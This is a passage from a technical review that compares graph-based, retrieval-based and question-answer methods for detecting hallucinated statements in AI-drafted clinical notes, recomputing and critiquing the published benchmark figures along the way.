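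A graph should also help with S4 (the appendectomy). A text search that finds no appendectomy may have missed it, but a short list of all the patient's procedures gives a fairly clear answer if the list is complete.

For S3, the published design is less promising. The invented record would produce roughly these relations:

- patient → has diagnosis → pneumonia
- patient → prescribed → aspirin 81 mg
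- patient → prescribed → warfarin
- patient → shows → chest pain

The graph has no relation for stopping or pausing a drug, so none fits "anticoagulation held". The extracting model might put the note in the description of the warfarin entity, where the judge would see it. It might also omit the note, or create an "anticoagulation" entity and attach it with "prescribed", which would turn evidence against S3 into evidence for it. With text retrieval, the day-3 note is at least in the index, where a wider search can find it, whereas searching the graph can't recover a note that was never stored there.

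Ye and colleagues say their graph can reveal inconsistencies about stopped medication, but they later describe temporal reasoning as a bottleneck and leave timestamped edges (relations with dates attached) to future work. Checking S3 requires a dated "held" relation and a link recording that warfarin is an anticoagulant. Their graph contains only what is in the record, so a capable judge would have to supply the drug's class from its own knowledge.

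### Turning claims into database queries

Much of a patient's record is in tables with dates, which software can query directly. *DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to translate each claim into SQL, the standard language for database queries. Tagging software first finds the medical terms in the claim and converts them to standard codes, so that "blood thinner" and "anticoagulant" are treated as the same term. The model receives the tagged claim and the names of the tables and columns, but none of the patient's data. It writes a query and specifies how many matching rows would make the claim true. The database runs the query on the patient's tables and on a graph of 7.3 million general medical relations, such as "warfarin is a blood thinner". If the query returns no rows, the answer is Not Enough Information. Otherwise, the number of rows determines whether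 the answer is True or False.

The researchers used 20 templates to generate 4,250 claims about 100 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. The table shows percentage accuracy by the number of patient tables a claim involves and whether the claim requires the medical graph.

| System | One table, no graph needed | Two tables, no graph needed | One table, graph needed | Two tables, graph needed |
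|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DOSSIER* with Claude 2 | 84.2 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| Without the medical graph | 82.5 | 73.1 | 52.0 | 53.4 |
| Without the term tagging | 66.6 | 48.3 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| Without either | 79.3 | 82.6 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| MedAlpaca 7B reading retrieved rows | 52.8 | 44.6 | 41.5 | 37.3 |

The correct answer is Not Enough Information for half of all the claims, so always giving that answer would score 50% overall. On claims that need general medical knowledge, scores are roughly 50% without the graph and 69% to 75% with it. On claims that don't, the graph adds little, and on two-table claims the version with neither component did best. The last row is not a fair test of plain retrieval, because MedAlpaca is far weaker than Claude 2. Zhang and colleagues didn't try Claude 2 on the retrieved rows because they kept patient data away from commercial models for privacy.

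They also examined 50 of the system's errors. In 34% the taggers missed a term, in 22% the query had a logical mistake, and in 14% the model picked the wrong code. Rewording the claims lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 73.8%, which matters because real drafts don't follow templates. In 100 cases where the system correctly answered True or False, the rows it returned always supported the answer.

The rule about empty results works for S4 but not for S2. A query for aspirin at 325 mg would find nothing, so the answer would be Not Enough Information even though the 81 mg entry contradicts the sentence. A better query would fetch every aspirin entry and compare the doses. For S3, a table of administered doses could show a gap after day 3, and the medical graph contains the link between warfarin and anticoagulants. But *DOSSIER* doesn't process free text, so it would miss the note that explains the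 gap.

### Matching propositions by rule

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* describes a checker that uses no LLM at all. It converts both the summary and the record into propositions with four parts:

p = (entity, attribute, value, time)

S2 might become the proposition (aspirin, dose, 325 mg, during stay). The checker finds the most similar proposition from the record and uses fixed rules to test the pair for a reversed negation, a conflicting number, events in the wrong order, states that can't occur together, and missing consequences, such as pneumonia without antibiotics. A sixth check looks for omissions. The checker labels a proposition Not Supported if it fails any check.

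On 3,786 propositions from 104 summaries of MIMIC-III records, the checker had a precision of 0.890, a recall of 0.823 and an F1 of 0.856. These figures are misleading for hallucination detection because they count *supported* statements as positives. The reported counts and recall imply the following results.

| | Checker accepts | Checker flags |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 2,340 | 502 |
| Unsupported | 288 | 656 |

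With hallucinations as the positive class, precision is 0.57, recall is 0.69 and F1 is 0.62. A checker that accepted every proposition would catch no errors, yet its F1 by the study's measure would be 0.858, slightly above the published score.

The study also reports that removing any one check lowers recall, in one case from 0.823 to 0.656. This can't happen under the rules described, because removing a check can only turn flagged propositions into accepted ones, so recall for supported statements should stay the same or rise. Either the ablation changed something else or the figures are wrong.

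The comparison with *DOSSIER* is no more reliable, because the two systems performed different tasks. The checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* sorted statements from summaries into two classes, while *DOSSIER* sorted template claims into three. The paper reports an accuracy of 79.1% against *DOSSIER*'s 78.6% and concludes that the new checker is better.

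On a manually annotated subset, 95.8% of the extracted propositions were correct, and they covered 92.9% of those annotators expected. Common errors included missing time information. Clinicians reviewed the extracted propositions before the checker used them, so a fully automatic version might do worse.

The checker would catch S2 because 325 and 81 differ. It would probably miss S3 because it compares each proposition with only one from the record, and the warfarin order looks more like S3 than "anticoagulation held" does.

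### Can the shape of a graph reveal an error?

Another method uses less compute by skipping the judge and measuring how well a text connects to its evidence. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) tests this on 5,767 answers from RAGTruth, written by six models. The graph for each answer contains the question, the retrieved passages and the answer's sentences. Software links a passage to a sentence if their similarity is at least 0.4, and links passages to the question and to each other in the same way. These links mean only that two texts are similar, unlike the typed relations in a patient graph.

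Shen computed five measures:

- coverage, the share of sentences with a link to at least one passage
- support density, the average share of passages linked to a sentence
- agreement, the average similarity between linked passages
- connectivity, the share of sentences that a path connects to the question
- isolation, the share of sentences with no links

Isolation is just 1 minus coverage, so there are really four. A combined score leaves out agreement:

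Score = (coverage + support density + connectivity − isolation) / 3

If the method works, accurate answers should score higher than hallucinated ones. They did for the three Llama 2 models, but the hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. Shen's explanation is that the Llama models' hallucinations stray from the sources, while the other models' hallucinations closely follow the sources' wording. In one case, GPT-4 added an unsupported step to instructions for cleaning a keyboard, and the answer still got a perfect score.

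The explanation is plausible, but the reversal depends heavily on the similarity threshold. The table shows the average score of accurate answers minus that of hallucinated ones, so positive numbers are good.

| Model that wrote the answers | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | +0.016 | +0.031 | +0.037 | +0.035 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.029 | +0.074 | +0.092 | +0.115 |
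| Llama 2 70B | +0.007 | +0.027 | +0.041 | +0.052 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.094 | +0.113 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.008 | +0.048 | +0.102 | +0.085 |
| GPT-4 | −0.038 | −0.023 | +0.019 | +0.060 |

At thresholds of 0.6 and above, all six models show the intended pattern. A detector should be set to find errors, and the higher thresholds look better for that than 0.4, which Shen prefers because it separates the model families most clearly. The GPT results also rest on very few errors, since at the overall hallucination rates the test set would contain about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4 and eleven from GPT-3.5.

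Detection was poor in any case. At 0.4, a classifier using all five measures had an AUC of 0.556, where 0.5 is chance, and coverage alone did slightly better at 0.589. This shows why a judge is necessary. S2 is very similar to the aspirin entry that contradicts it, so a similarity-based measure would count that entry as support. The result doesn't count against *CuraView*, whose judge reads the evidence and doesn't rely on the graph's shape.

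### Graph against flat evidence

A fair test of graphs would give the same judge the same record, once as text and once as a graph. Published studies come close but usually change something else too. *CliCARE* (Li, Liang and colleagues) includes dates in its patient graphs, which *CuraView* does not. Each hospital visit has an exact date, and events within a visit have a relative order, so the graph could record that a drug was ordered and then withheld. The system uses the graphs to write summaries and treatment recommendations for cancer patients, not to check them. The table shows scores for summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale of 1 to 5.

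| Method | Uses a graph | Chinese cancer records | MIMIC-IV cancer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | No | 2.74 | 3.56 |
| BriefContext | No | 4.53 | 4.35 |
| MedRAG | Yes | 4.47 | 4.48 |
| KG2RAG | Yes | 3.85 | 3.75 |
| GNN-RAG | Yes | 3.61 | 3.68 |
| *CliCARE* | Yes | 4.98 | 4.40 |

All the graph methods beat standard retrieval. But so did BriefContext, which splits a long text into parts, processes each and combines the results. It outscored two of the four graph methods on both datasets and a third on the Chinese records. As in the original GraphRAG tests, covering all the material seems to account for much of the gain. *CliCARE* also adds treatment guidelines and condenses older notes, so its lead isn't due to the graph alone. Three language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigned the scores. Their ratings correlated at about 0.7 with those of three oncologists.

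*Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* (2026) studies how to verify claims about events in a patient's record over time, a task much closer to checking S3. One of its baselines retrieved text and another combined text with a graph. Of the claims whose correct label was not "supported", the text baseline labelled 96.6% "supported" and the graph baseline 93.1%. Both accepted nearly every claim for which the search returned anything. The paper's proposed system searches separately for evidence for and against each claim. For S3, that would resemble the wider text search suggested earlier, so it doesn't require a graph.

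## What the direct comparison of the three methods shows

Ye and colleagues appear to have published the only test that runs all three methods on the same sentences from clinical notes. They report that the graph method leads by about 0.2 in F1. In their tables, its lead is only 0.02 to 0.03 when the same judge works with each kind of evidence.

### The published comparison

Ye and colleagues compared *CuraView* with two baselines they built themselves, one for retrieval judging and one for question-answer consistency. The test set contains 1,103 sentences from the hospital courses of 50 patients. A language model had rewritten some of these sentences to introduce errors.

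| Method | Errors counted | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CuraView* | Contradictions only (E4) | 90.9% | 76.5% | 0.831 |
| *CuraView* | All errors (E3 and E4) | 83.5% | 81.2% | 0.823 |
| Retrieval judging (RAGTruth-style) | All errors | 83.9% | 51.6% | 0.639 |
| Question-answer consistency (QAGS-style) | All errors | 85.0% | 50.2% | 0.631 |

Both baselines found about as many errors as *CuraView*, but roughly half of their flags were false alarms. Ye and colleagues attribute the false alarms to flat retrieval, which they argue returns passages that look relevant but aren't. They say the comparison isolates the graph's contribution because neither baseline uses a patient graph or evidence grades.

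The quoted margins of 0.192 and 0.200 compare *CuraView*'s score on contradictions with the baselines' scores on all errors, and the paper cautions readers to keep this in mind when comparing recall. The mismatch has little effect on *CuraView*'s lead, which is still 0.184 and 0.192 when its score also covers all errors.

The bigger problem is that the methods used different judges. *CuraView* used Qwen3-14B, an open model that Ye and colleagues fine-tuned on errors from the same generator that produced the test errors. The baselines used the commercial model Qwen3-Plus without this fine-tuning. *CuraView* also reruns its judge when a verdict and its grade are inconsistent, and Ye and colleagues don't report whether the baselines had a similar check.

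### The same judge with each kind of evidence

Ye and colleagues also ran Qwen3-Plus inside *CuraView* and report the result in a separate table of models. They don't compare it with the baselines, but the judge, the patients and the errors counted are the same. The next table combines the two sets of results. Its last column is an estimate of how many of the 1,103 sentences each system wrongly flagged, assuming 40% of the 1,103 contained errors.

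| Judge | Evidence | Recall | Precision | F1 | False alarms (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus | Questions and answers | 85.0% | 50.2% | 0.631 | 372 |
| Qwen3-Plus | Retrieved passages | 83.9% | 51.6% | 0.639 | 347 |
| Qwen3-Plus | Patient graph | 83.3% | 54.4% | 0.658 | 308 |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | Patient graph | 74.9% | 80.8% | 0.777 | 79 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on unfiltered data | Patient graph | 84.1% | 68.1% | 0.753 | 174 |
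| Qwen3-14B, tuned on filtered data | Patient graph | 83.5% | 81.2% | 0.823 | 85 |

With Qwen3-Plus as the judge, the graph scores 0.019 higher than retrieved passages and 0.027 higher than question-answer consistency. All three versions flag far too many sentences. The graph version raises somewhat fewer false alarms, so it may be slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. At 40% prevalence, a score of 0.658 on this many sentences has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.03 if the sentences are independent. Sentences about the same patient aren't fully independent, which would widen the margin. A test that paired the verdicts sentence by sentence could detect a smaller difference, but Ye and colleagues report neither such a test nor confidence intervals.

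Replacing Qwen3-Plus with the untuned Qwen3-14B as the judge, while keeping the graph, raises F1 by 0.119. Fine-tuning on filtered data adds another 0.046. The best version of *CuraView* scores 0.184 higher than retrieval judging. About a tenth of that gain came with the change from passages to the graph, two thirds with the change of judge and a quarter with fine-tuning.

A weakness of this breakdown is that nobody has run Qwen3-14B on retrieved passages. A graph could help a small model more than a large one, because a small model may cope badly with long, messy text. If so, the breakdown understates the graph's contribution. It is equally possible that Qwen3-14B would do as well with passages as with a graph.

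Other research makes it plausible that the choice of judge has a large effect. *Bi'an* (2025), a benchmark in English and Chinese for detecting hallucinations in answers based on supplied text, includes two sets of examples from RAGTruth. On the question-answering set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.1 and the 70B version 85.7. On the business descriptions, they scored 40.6 and 71.2. The larger judge therefore scored about 16 and 31 points higher, with no graph involved. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for the task in *Bi'an* scored 80.7 and 81.4 on the two sets, close to GPT-4o's 84.0 and 80.0.

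It is less obvious why the smaller Qwen model beats the larger one without any training. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* that size does not guarantee a better judge. They asked models to sort news summaries into three classes: correct, containing true added information, and containing false added information. When prompted to reason step by step, Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.473 and GPT-4o 0.464, against 0.319 for random guessing.

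*CuraView*'s scoring may also treat some of Qwen3-Plus's justified flags as false alarms. Some of the clinicians' unchanged sentences probably lack support in the record but still count as correct. Clinicians would have to read the flagged sentences to determine how many flags are justified.

### Contradictions and all errors

The choice of which errors to count can matter more than the choice of method. With the graph, Qwen3-Plus scores 0.658 on all errors but 0.791 on contradictions alone, because its precision rises from 54.4% to 84.2%. Most of its false alarms must therefore be sentences it graded unsupported, which are excluded when only contradictions count. The text baselines might improve in the same way, but Ye and colleagues report no contradiction scores for them.

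For the untuned Qwen3-14B, the effect runs in the opposite direction.

| Judge, with the patient graph | Recall (E4) | Precision (E4) | F1 (E4) | F1 (all errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Plus | 74.5% | 84.2% | 0.791 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 43.0% | 77.9% | 0.554 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on unfiltered data | 74.8% | 86.7% | 0.803 | 0.753 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned on filtered data | 90.9% | 76.5% | 0.831 | 0.823 |

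The untuned model found 74.9% of all errors but only 43.0% of contradictions, which is odd because contradictions made up about 95% of the errors in the training data. The most likely explanation is that it flagged many contradictions as errors but graded them E3 instead of E4, so they count as misses in the contradiction score.

This changes how to interpret another headline result. Ye and colleagues report that fine-tuning improved F1 on contradictions by 50%, from 0.554 to 0.831. F1 on all errors improved by only 6%, from 0.777 to 0.823. Much of the 50% therefore seems to come from the model learning when to apply the "E4" label to sentences it would have flagged anyway. That is useful if a hospital shows clinicians only the E4 flags, but it does much less to help find errors.

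Training on the unfiltered data lowered the model's score on all errors from 0.777 to 0.753. The filter removed malformed examples, examples with inconsistent grades, and rewrites that were hard to tell from the original sentence. Ye and colleagues don't report how many examples remained or whether they also filtered the test sentences. If they did, the test would contain fewer subtle errors than the generator normally produces.

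### How well does flagging everything do?

A detector with 85% recall and 50% precision may have learned very little, depending on how common errors are. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, worked out the best strategy for a classifier that cannot tell good items from bad. Suppose that a share p of n sentences are errors and that the classifier flags c sentences at random. It catches pc errors on average, which gives

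Expected F1 = 2pc / (pn + c)

The value rises with every extra flag, so the best strategy is to flag all n sentences. Recall is then 1, precision is p, and

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

| Share of sentences with errors | F1 from flagging every sentence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.57 |
| 46% | 0.63 |
| 47% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.67 |

At 40%, the text baselines would beat this crude strategy by only 0.06 to 0.07. At 46% or 47% they would equal it, and at 50% the strategy would beat all three versions that used Qwen3-Plus. The tuned Qwen3-14B would remain well ahead in every case.

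Ye and colleagues don't report the share of errors in their test set. It isn't clear whether the generator's default of 40% applies to all sentences or only to those it classifies as suitable, and the software discards some failed rewrites. The true share could therefore be below 40%, which would make the baselines look better. The training data suggest a higher share, since the counts by error type add up to 4,042 and the unfiltered training pool has 4,600 samples. If both figures describe the same pool, 88% of its samples are errors.

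The test set can't be like that, because at most 54% of its sentences can contain errors. The question-answer baseline's precision and recall imply that it raised 0.84 false alarms for every real error in the set. Each false alarm requires a correct sentence, so if p is the share of sentences with errors, p × 0.84 can't exceed 1 − p. Within that limit, the baselines could still have succeeded modestly or failed completely.

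### The ablation

Ye and colleagues also cite an ablation as evidence for the graph. An ablation changes one component of a system to measure its effect. When they replaced GraphRAG's standard prompts with their medical ones, detection F1 rose 43%, from 0.553 to 0.791. They conclude that reliable checking requires graph-structured evidence.

Both versions in this test use a graph, one fragmented and one connected. The result is good evidence that a badly built graph harms detection, but not that a well-built one beats plain text. Testing that would require a third version in which the same judge reads retrieved passages and is scored on the same errors. That version could score below both graphs (0.553 and 0.791), between them or above both.

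The test is hard to interpret even as a comparison of two graphs, because Ye and colleagues don't name the judge. The higher score exactly matches Qwen3-Plus's result on contradictions, so Qwen3-Plus presumably produced it. The lower score, 0.553, is almost identical to the untuned Qwen3-14B's 0.554 on contradictions. This may be a coincidence, but if the two scores came from different judges, the 43% difference would be partly due to the change of model.

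Across all 250 patients, Ye and colleagues found no relation between the length of a patient's record and *CuraView*'s F1 with Qwen3-Plus as the judge (a correlation of 0.08, where 0 means none). They take this as a sign of robustness, but they didn't repeat the analysis for the text baselines, which may have been just as stable. It is therefore unclear whether a graph helps most with long records, where a text search has more to miss.

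### A test with a fixed judge

*Search Broadly, Seek Evidence on Both Sides, Decide Narrowly* includes the text-only version that the ablation lacks. Its task is different because the claims don't come from notes drafted by a model. They are about relations between events in a record, such as whether kidney failure followed a dose of an antibiotic. However, every method gets the same patient data, evidence limit and judge (Qwen3-32B). The table shows balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

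| Evidence given to the judge | Order of events, from notes | Drug and side effect, from notes | Order of events, from tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 62.4% | 50.2% |
| Text only | 50.0% | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Graph only | 47.8% | 48.7% | 66.4% |
| Graph and text, loosely combined | 51.7% | 50.4% | 62.6% |
| The proposed system | 78.6% | 67.3% | 96.8% |

A plain graph beat text on only the last task, where the database already records the time of each event. On the two tasks based on notes, the graph did slightly worse than text, and both were close to guessing.

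The proposed system also uses a graph, but it links each event to the original table row or passage, and the judge receives only the evidence, without the search rankings. In a separate test on 240 claims, a version with just the linked graph scored 70.0%. Searching for contrary evidence raised this to 72.5%, and scoring the evidence for and against separately raised it to 75.0%.

The study also ran six published retrieval methods, most of them graph-based, on the same data with the same judge. All six beat plain text on all three tasks, scoring 56.5% to 72.3% on the first. So graphs can help by more than 0.02, at least for questions about how events relate. The results also vary so much between graph methods that readers can conclude little about graphs in general from *CuraView*'s score, or about text from two text baselines.

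### What is missing about the baselines

Ye and colleagues used their own versions of the two methods as baselines and describe each in about a sentence. For retrieval judging, they don't give the prompt, the search technique, or the number and length of the passages the judge received. For question-answer consistency, they also leave out the rule for comparing answers, along with the settings already mentioned.

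Settings like these can easily change a score by more than 0.02. In the *VeriFact* tests, retrieving more facts raised agreement with clinicians by about 20 percentage points. If the retrieval baseline received only a few passages, many of its false alarms may have come from missing evidence, and with more passages it might have scored higher than the graph method.

The F1 scores also depend on the threshold for flagging a sentence. Lipton and colleagues proved that a detector with accurate probabilities gets its best F1 by flagging every sentence whose chance of being an error is at least half that best F1. If the best possible F1 were 0.80, the detector should flag any sentence with at least a 40% chance of being wrong. Ye and colleagues don't report adjusting either baseline's threshold this way, whereas their main model had training data and a validation set.

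The references don't explain how the two baselines work either. For the retrieval baseline, Ye and colleagues cite *Bi'an*, which includes examples from RAGTruth but is a separate benchmark. For the question-answer baseline, they cite the study by Qi and colleagues, which tests LLM judges on news summaries and did not introduce QAGS. These citations don't affect the scores, and they look like a mix-up, because elsewhere Ye and colleagues cite the same two papers appropriately to justify choosing a Qwen model.

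### Did the evidence contain the original sentences?

The test sentences come from the dataset for the "Discharge Me!" competition. *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation* (2024) explains that the organisers used a pattern-matching program to copy the hospital course out of each discharge summary. They left the original text in the summary, which can mislead anyone who uses the dataset to check facts. The competition's website, Stanford AIMI's *Discharge Me!* (2024), warns entrants that the full text is still there and that they have to remove the copied sections themselves before giving the rest to a model.

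Some entrants describe removing the target sections. He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Shimo Lab at "Discharge Me!"*, removed both. When generating the hospital course, they also left out every section after it, since a clinician would not have written those yet.

Ye and colleagues don't mention removing anything. They name diagnosis codes, emergency department stays and triage data as sources for the graph, but these are unlikely to have supplied all its drugs and lab results. *Discharge Me* (Xu, 2024), which describes the dataset, mentions no table of hospital prescriptions or lab results, so the discharge text is the most likely source. If that text still included the hospital course and the generator had changed a patient's aspirin dose, the graph could hold the correct dose, taken from the same sentence that the generator rewrote.

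The baselines' low precision suggests that they, at least, did not have the original sentences. If the text they searched had included the hospital course, each unchanged sentence would have matched a word-for-word copy of itself, and a judge given that copy should almost never raise a false alarm. About half of the baselines' flags were false, so either the hospital course was missing from their evidence or the search was very poor.

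The scores are less informative for the graph. A graph of 28 entities can't hold every detail of a hospital course, so even with a leak the judge would lack evidence for many true sentences. The leak would help mainly with drugs, diagnoses and test results, the facts the generator changed most often. If the graph drew on the hospital course and the baselines did not, even the lead of 0.02 to 0.03 could come from the leak.

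Removing the hospital course would solve only part of the problem. The rest of a discharge summary includes the final diagnosis and the list of medications at discharge, which the clinician wrote at about the same time as the hospital course. Stanford AIMI told entrants to use only the sections that a clinician would reasonably have when writing the hospital course. A checker that can use the finished summary has an easier task than one limited to the notes made during the stay.

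Ye and colleagues could settle the question by searching the text behind each graph for the original versions of the rewritten sentences. They plan to release their software and labelled data, which would let others run the same search. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public code, later version of the paper or published reply. Anyone who repeats the test will also need a judge they can run without violating the data agreement, because the competition's rules say that sending the records to a third party through an API violates it.

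## Which errors each method misses and which correct sentences it flags

The text-based methods don't appear to miss more errors than the graph-based one. In the test by Ye and colleagues, all three methods caught between 83.5% and 85.0% of the errors, and the measured difference was in false alarms. However, Ye and colleagues published no breakdown of the baselines' results by type of error, so the methods may have missed different kinds. Running two methods together would catch nearly all the errors if they missed different ones, but no more than one method alone if they missed the same ones.

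### Finding an error and naming it

*CuraView* reports scores by error type, but they measure whether the detector labelled each error correctly, which is harder than detecting an error.

| Error type | F1 for naming it, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.632 | 0.625 |
| Number | 0.514 | 0.600 |
| Medication | 0.381 | 0.594 |
| Test result | 0.081 | 0.482 |
| Diagnosis | 0.095 | 0.278 |
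| Negation | 0.109 | 0.154 |
| Invented fact | 0.058 | 0.111 |

These scores can be low even when F1 for detection is above 0.8, because a wrong label counts as both a miss for the correct type and a false alarm for the type the detector chose. Suppose a test contains 20 negation errors. The detector flags 18 of them but labels only 2 as negation, and it also gives that label to 4 other sentences. It has found 90% of the errors, but its F1 for the negation label is 4/26, or 0.154.

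The types also overlap, but the detector has to pick one. Changing "no history of diabetes" to "history of diabetes" reverses a negation and gives a wrong diagnosis, and a changed glucose reading is both a test result and a number. A wrong date fits only one type, which may be why the model named time errors best both before and after training. Ye and colleagues nevertheless take the lack of improvement on time errors as a sign that these remain difficult. Their example of a time error, an admission date changed from January 5 to January 15, is much easier than S3 (warfarin throughout the stay).

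A wrong label matters little to a clinician if the flag cites the right entry, but it matters more when researchers use the labels to count each kind of error a model makes, as in the Meditron-7B case.

### What each method should catch

The table below is argued from how the methods work, since no published test compares them by error type.

| Error | Retrieval judging | Question-answer consistency | Patient graph |
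|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or value (S2) | Good if the search returns the right entry | Good, and shows both values | Good if the graph stores the value |
| Reversed negation | Good if the search returns the right entry | Good with a yes-or-no question | Weak, with no relation for "does not have" |
| Wrong duration or order (S3) | Weak if the search returns only the order | Weak unless a question asks whether the drug continued | Weak without dates |
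| Facts in several entries | Weak if the search returns only some of them | Weak, since each question tends to cover one fact | Good if the links exist |
| Invented event (S4) | Flags it because the search finds nothing | Flags it unless the question presupposes the event | Clear if the list of events is complete |
| Exaggerated intensity (S5) | Depends on how strict the judge is | Good only if a question asks about severity | Depends on the judge and on whether the graph stores severity |
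| Wrong cause | Weak if both events are in the record | Good if a question asks for the reason | Weak, with no relation for causes |

### Doses, values and other details

In the first of three cases that Ye and colleagues describe, the detector caught both a changed diagnosis and a changed antibiotic in the same sentence. Each error conflicts with one explicit entry, so a text search that returned those two entries should do just as well.

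Some errors of detail involve anatomy rather than numbers. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* examined summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blood vessel, in stroke patients. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Stating the wrong side of the body accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, and naming the wrong reopened vessel for 31%. Swapping "left" and "right" makes little difference to a similarity search, so a judge has to notice the word, whereas the question "Which side?" tests it directly. *CuraView*'s graph has no entity type for body parts or sides, so it includes these details only if the extracting model happens to copy them into a description.

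Models also add details that nothing contradicts. *CliniCIRCA* (2026), which builds timelines from mental health notes, found that models added "twice daily" to drugs when the note gave no dosing. If the invented patient's record listed aspirin without a dose, S2 would be unsupported instead of contradicted, and a lenient judge might accept it because the drug is right.

### Negation

Negations seem to be much more common among natural errors than in *CuraView*'s training data, where they make up 8%. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences in notes drafted from primary-care consultations. They classed 82 as fabrications, 56 (29%) as negations, 33 as errors of context and 20 as errors about causes.

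A judge with the right passage should easily spot a reversed negation, but interpreting the record is sometimes harder. In *VERGE*, Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for six possible symptoms of bowel cancer, and a family history of the disease, in 578 clinical notes. Some notes contained a template that denied a symptom by default, while the doctor's own text described it. Telling the model to rely on the doctor's text raised recall from 0.715 to 0.755 but lowered precision from 0.706 to 0.625.

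True negative statements are also hard to verify, because clinicians rarely write down everything a patient doesn't have. *VERGE* accepts a negative statement unless a separate search finds contradicting text. The checker in *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026), which compares notes with transcripts of the visit, accepts one only if the patient or clinician explicitly denied the condition. If nobody mentioned diabetes, *VERGE* would accept "no history of diabetes" and the other checker would flag it.

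### Time, and facts in several places

S3 is difficult for all three methods, for the reasons given earlier. A related error may be more dangerous because it closely resembles the truth. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes (software that drafts visit notes) in use. It found two clusters of errors, 46 findings in all, that recorded a plan as if it had already been carried out, and it graded 44 of these findings critical. In one note, an ECG (a heart tracing) that had not yet been booked was recorded as performed. The study's panel verified this class of error least often, at 4.5%, so the true number is probably higher.

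All three methods could easily miss the ECG error. A search would return the plan to book an ECG, which closely resembles the false sentence. The question "What test did the patient have?" might get the answer "ECG" from both texts. A graph that stored the plan as patient → underwent → ECG would support the false sentence. Catching the error requires a judge that checks the tense of the original wording.

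The graph should have an advantage when the relevant facts are scattered across the record, but its links help only if the sentence and the graph use matching terms. Ye and colleagues report that *CuraView* misses some contradictions because of synonyms, such as "adult-onset diabetes" for "type 2 diabetes mellitus".

Collecting more evidence also makes it easier to attach the wrong evidence. *VERGE* flagged 367 of its own 4,033 findings for review. In 222 of them, the judge marked the evidence as not properly supporting the finding, while only 8 cited text that wasn't in the note. In one case, the model cited a real sentence about rectal bleeding as proof of abdominal pain. These counts come from the system's own checker, and 226 of the 367 findings kept their label after review, so not every flag was justified. Still, *CuraView*'s rule that an E4 verdict must cite a conflicting entry would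 not catch a real but irrelevant citation.

### Invented events

Fabrications were the largest group in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, at 43%. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, by Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewed 840 model outputs, and fabricated claims made up 45.7% of the errors. However, the researchers had asked the models to introduce errors into about three quarters of those outputs.

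*CuraView* probably misses invented facts more often than contradictions. Its recall is 90.9% on contradictions but 83.5% on all errors, and the only other errors in the test are invented facts, so recall on those must be lower. How much lower depends on their share of the test errors, which Ye and colleagues don't report. If the share was 20%, the detector flagged at most 54% of the invented facts, and if it was 30%, at most 66%. The share must have been higher than the 5% in the training data, because at 5% the contradictions alone would have put overall recall above 83.5%.

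The same calculation is impossible for the text baselines because each has only one recall figure. A judge that receives no relevant passage should flag S4 (the appendectomy), and the baselines' many false alarms suggest that they readily flag unsupported sentences. They may therefore catch more invented events than *CuraView* does, but also flag more true sentences for which they found no evidence.

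### Intensity and causes

*CuraView* partly failed on the second published case, the one with the invented heart attack. The generator had also changed the patient's chest pain to "severe" chest pain, and *CuraView* missed that word, the same error as in S5.

Ye and colleagues explain that words like "severe" and "mild" have no number in the record to check against, though pain is a partial exception because their data sources include the pain scores that nurses record at triage. A more basic reason may be that none of the seven error types clearly covers intensity, so the detector had little chance to learn about it. Aali and colleagues do have separate categories for overstating and understating urgency, severity or confidence. Confidence matters as much as severity, and *CliniCIRCA* found models adding "possible" to events that the notes recorded as fact.

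The record supports the chest pain in S5 but not its severity, so with any of the three methods, a strict judge would catch the error and a judge that accepts partial support would miss it. The wording of the judge's prompt probably matters more here than how the evidence is organised.

False causes are hard to detect because both events may be real. In the example from Chung and colleagues, *VeriFact* could reject septic shock as the reason for an intubation because its search returned notes that gave the actual reason. Without those notes, a judge might have accepted the link because septic shock and an intubation both appeared in the same record.

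Question-answer consistency should do well on errors about causes, because a question such as "Why was the patient intubated?" targets the disputed fact and the two texts give different answers. The graph should do worst, because *CuraView* has no relation for causes. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot reliably tell a claim such as doctors stopping a drug because kidney function improved from a hallucination. None of the three methods has a measured score on these errors.

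### Correct sentences that get flagged

In the third published case, the detector wrongly flagged a sentence about fluids for dehydration, a treatment that the discharge instructions only implied. Ye and colleagues point out that the detector at least chose E3 and did not report a conflict that did not exist. A text search might have found the instructions, but a judge would still have had to accept an implication as support.

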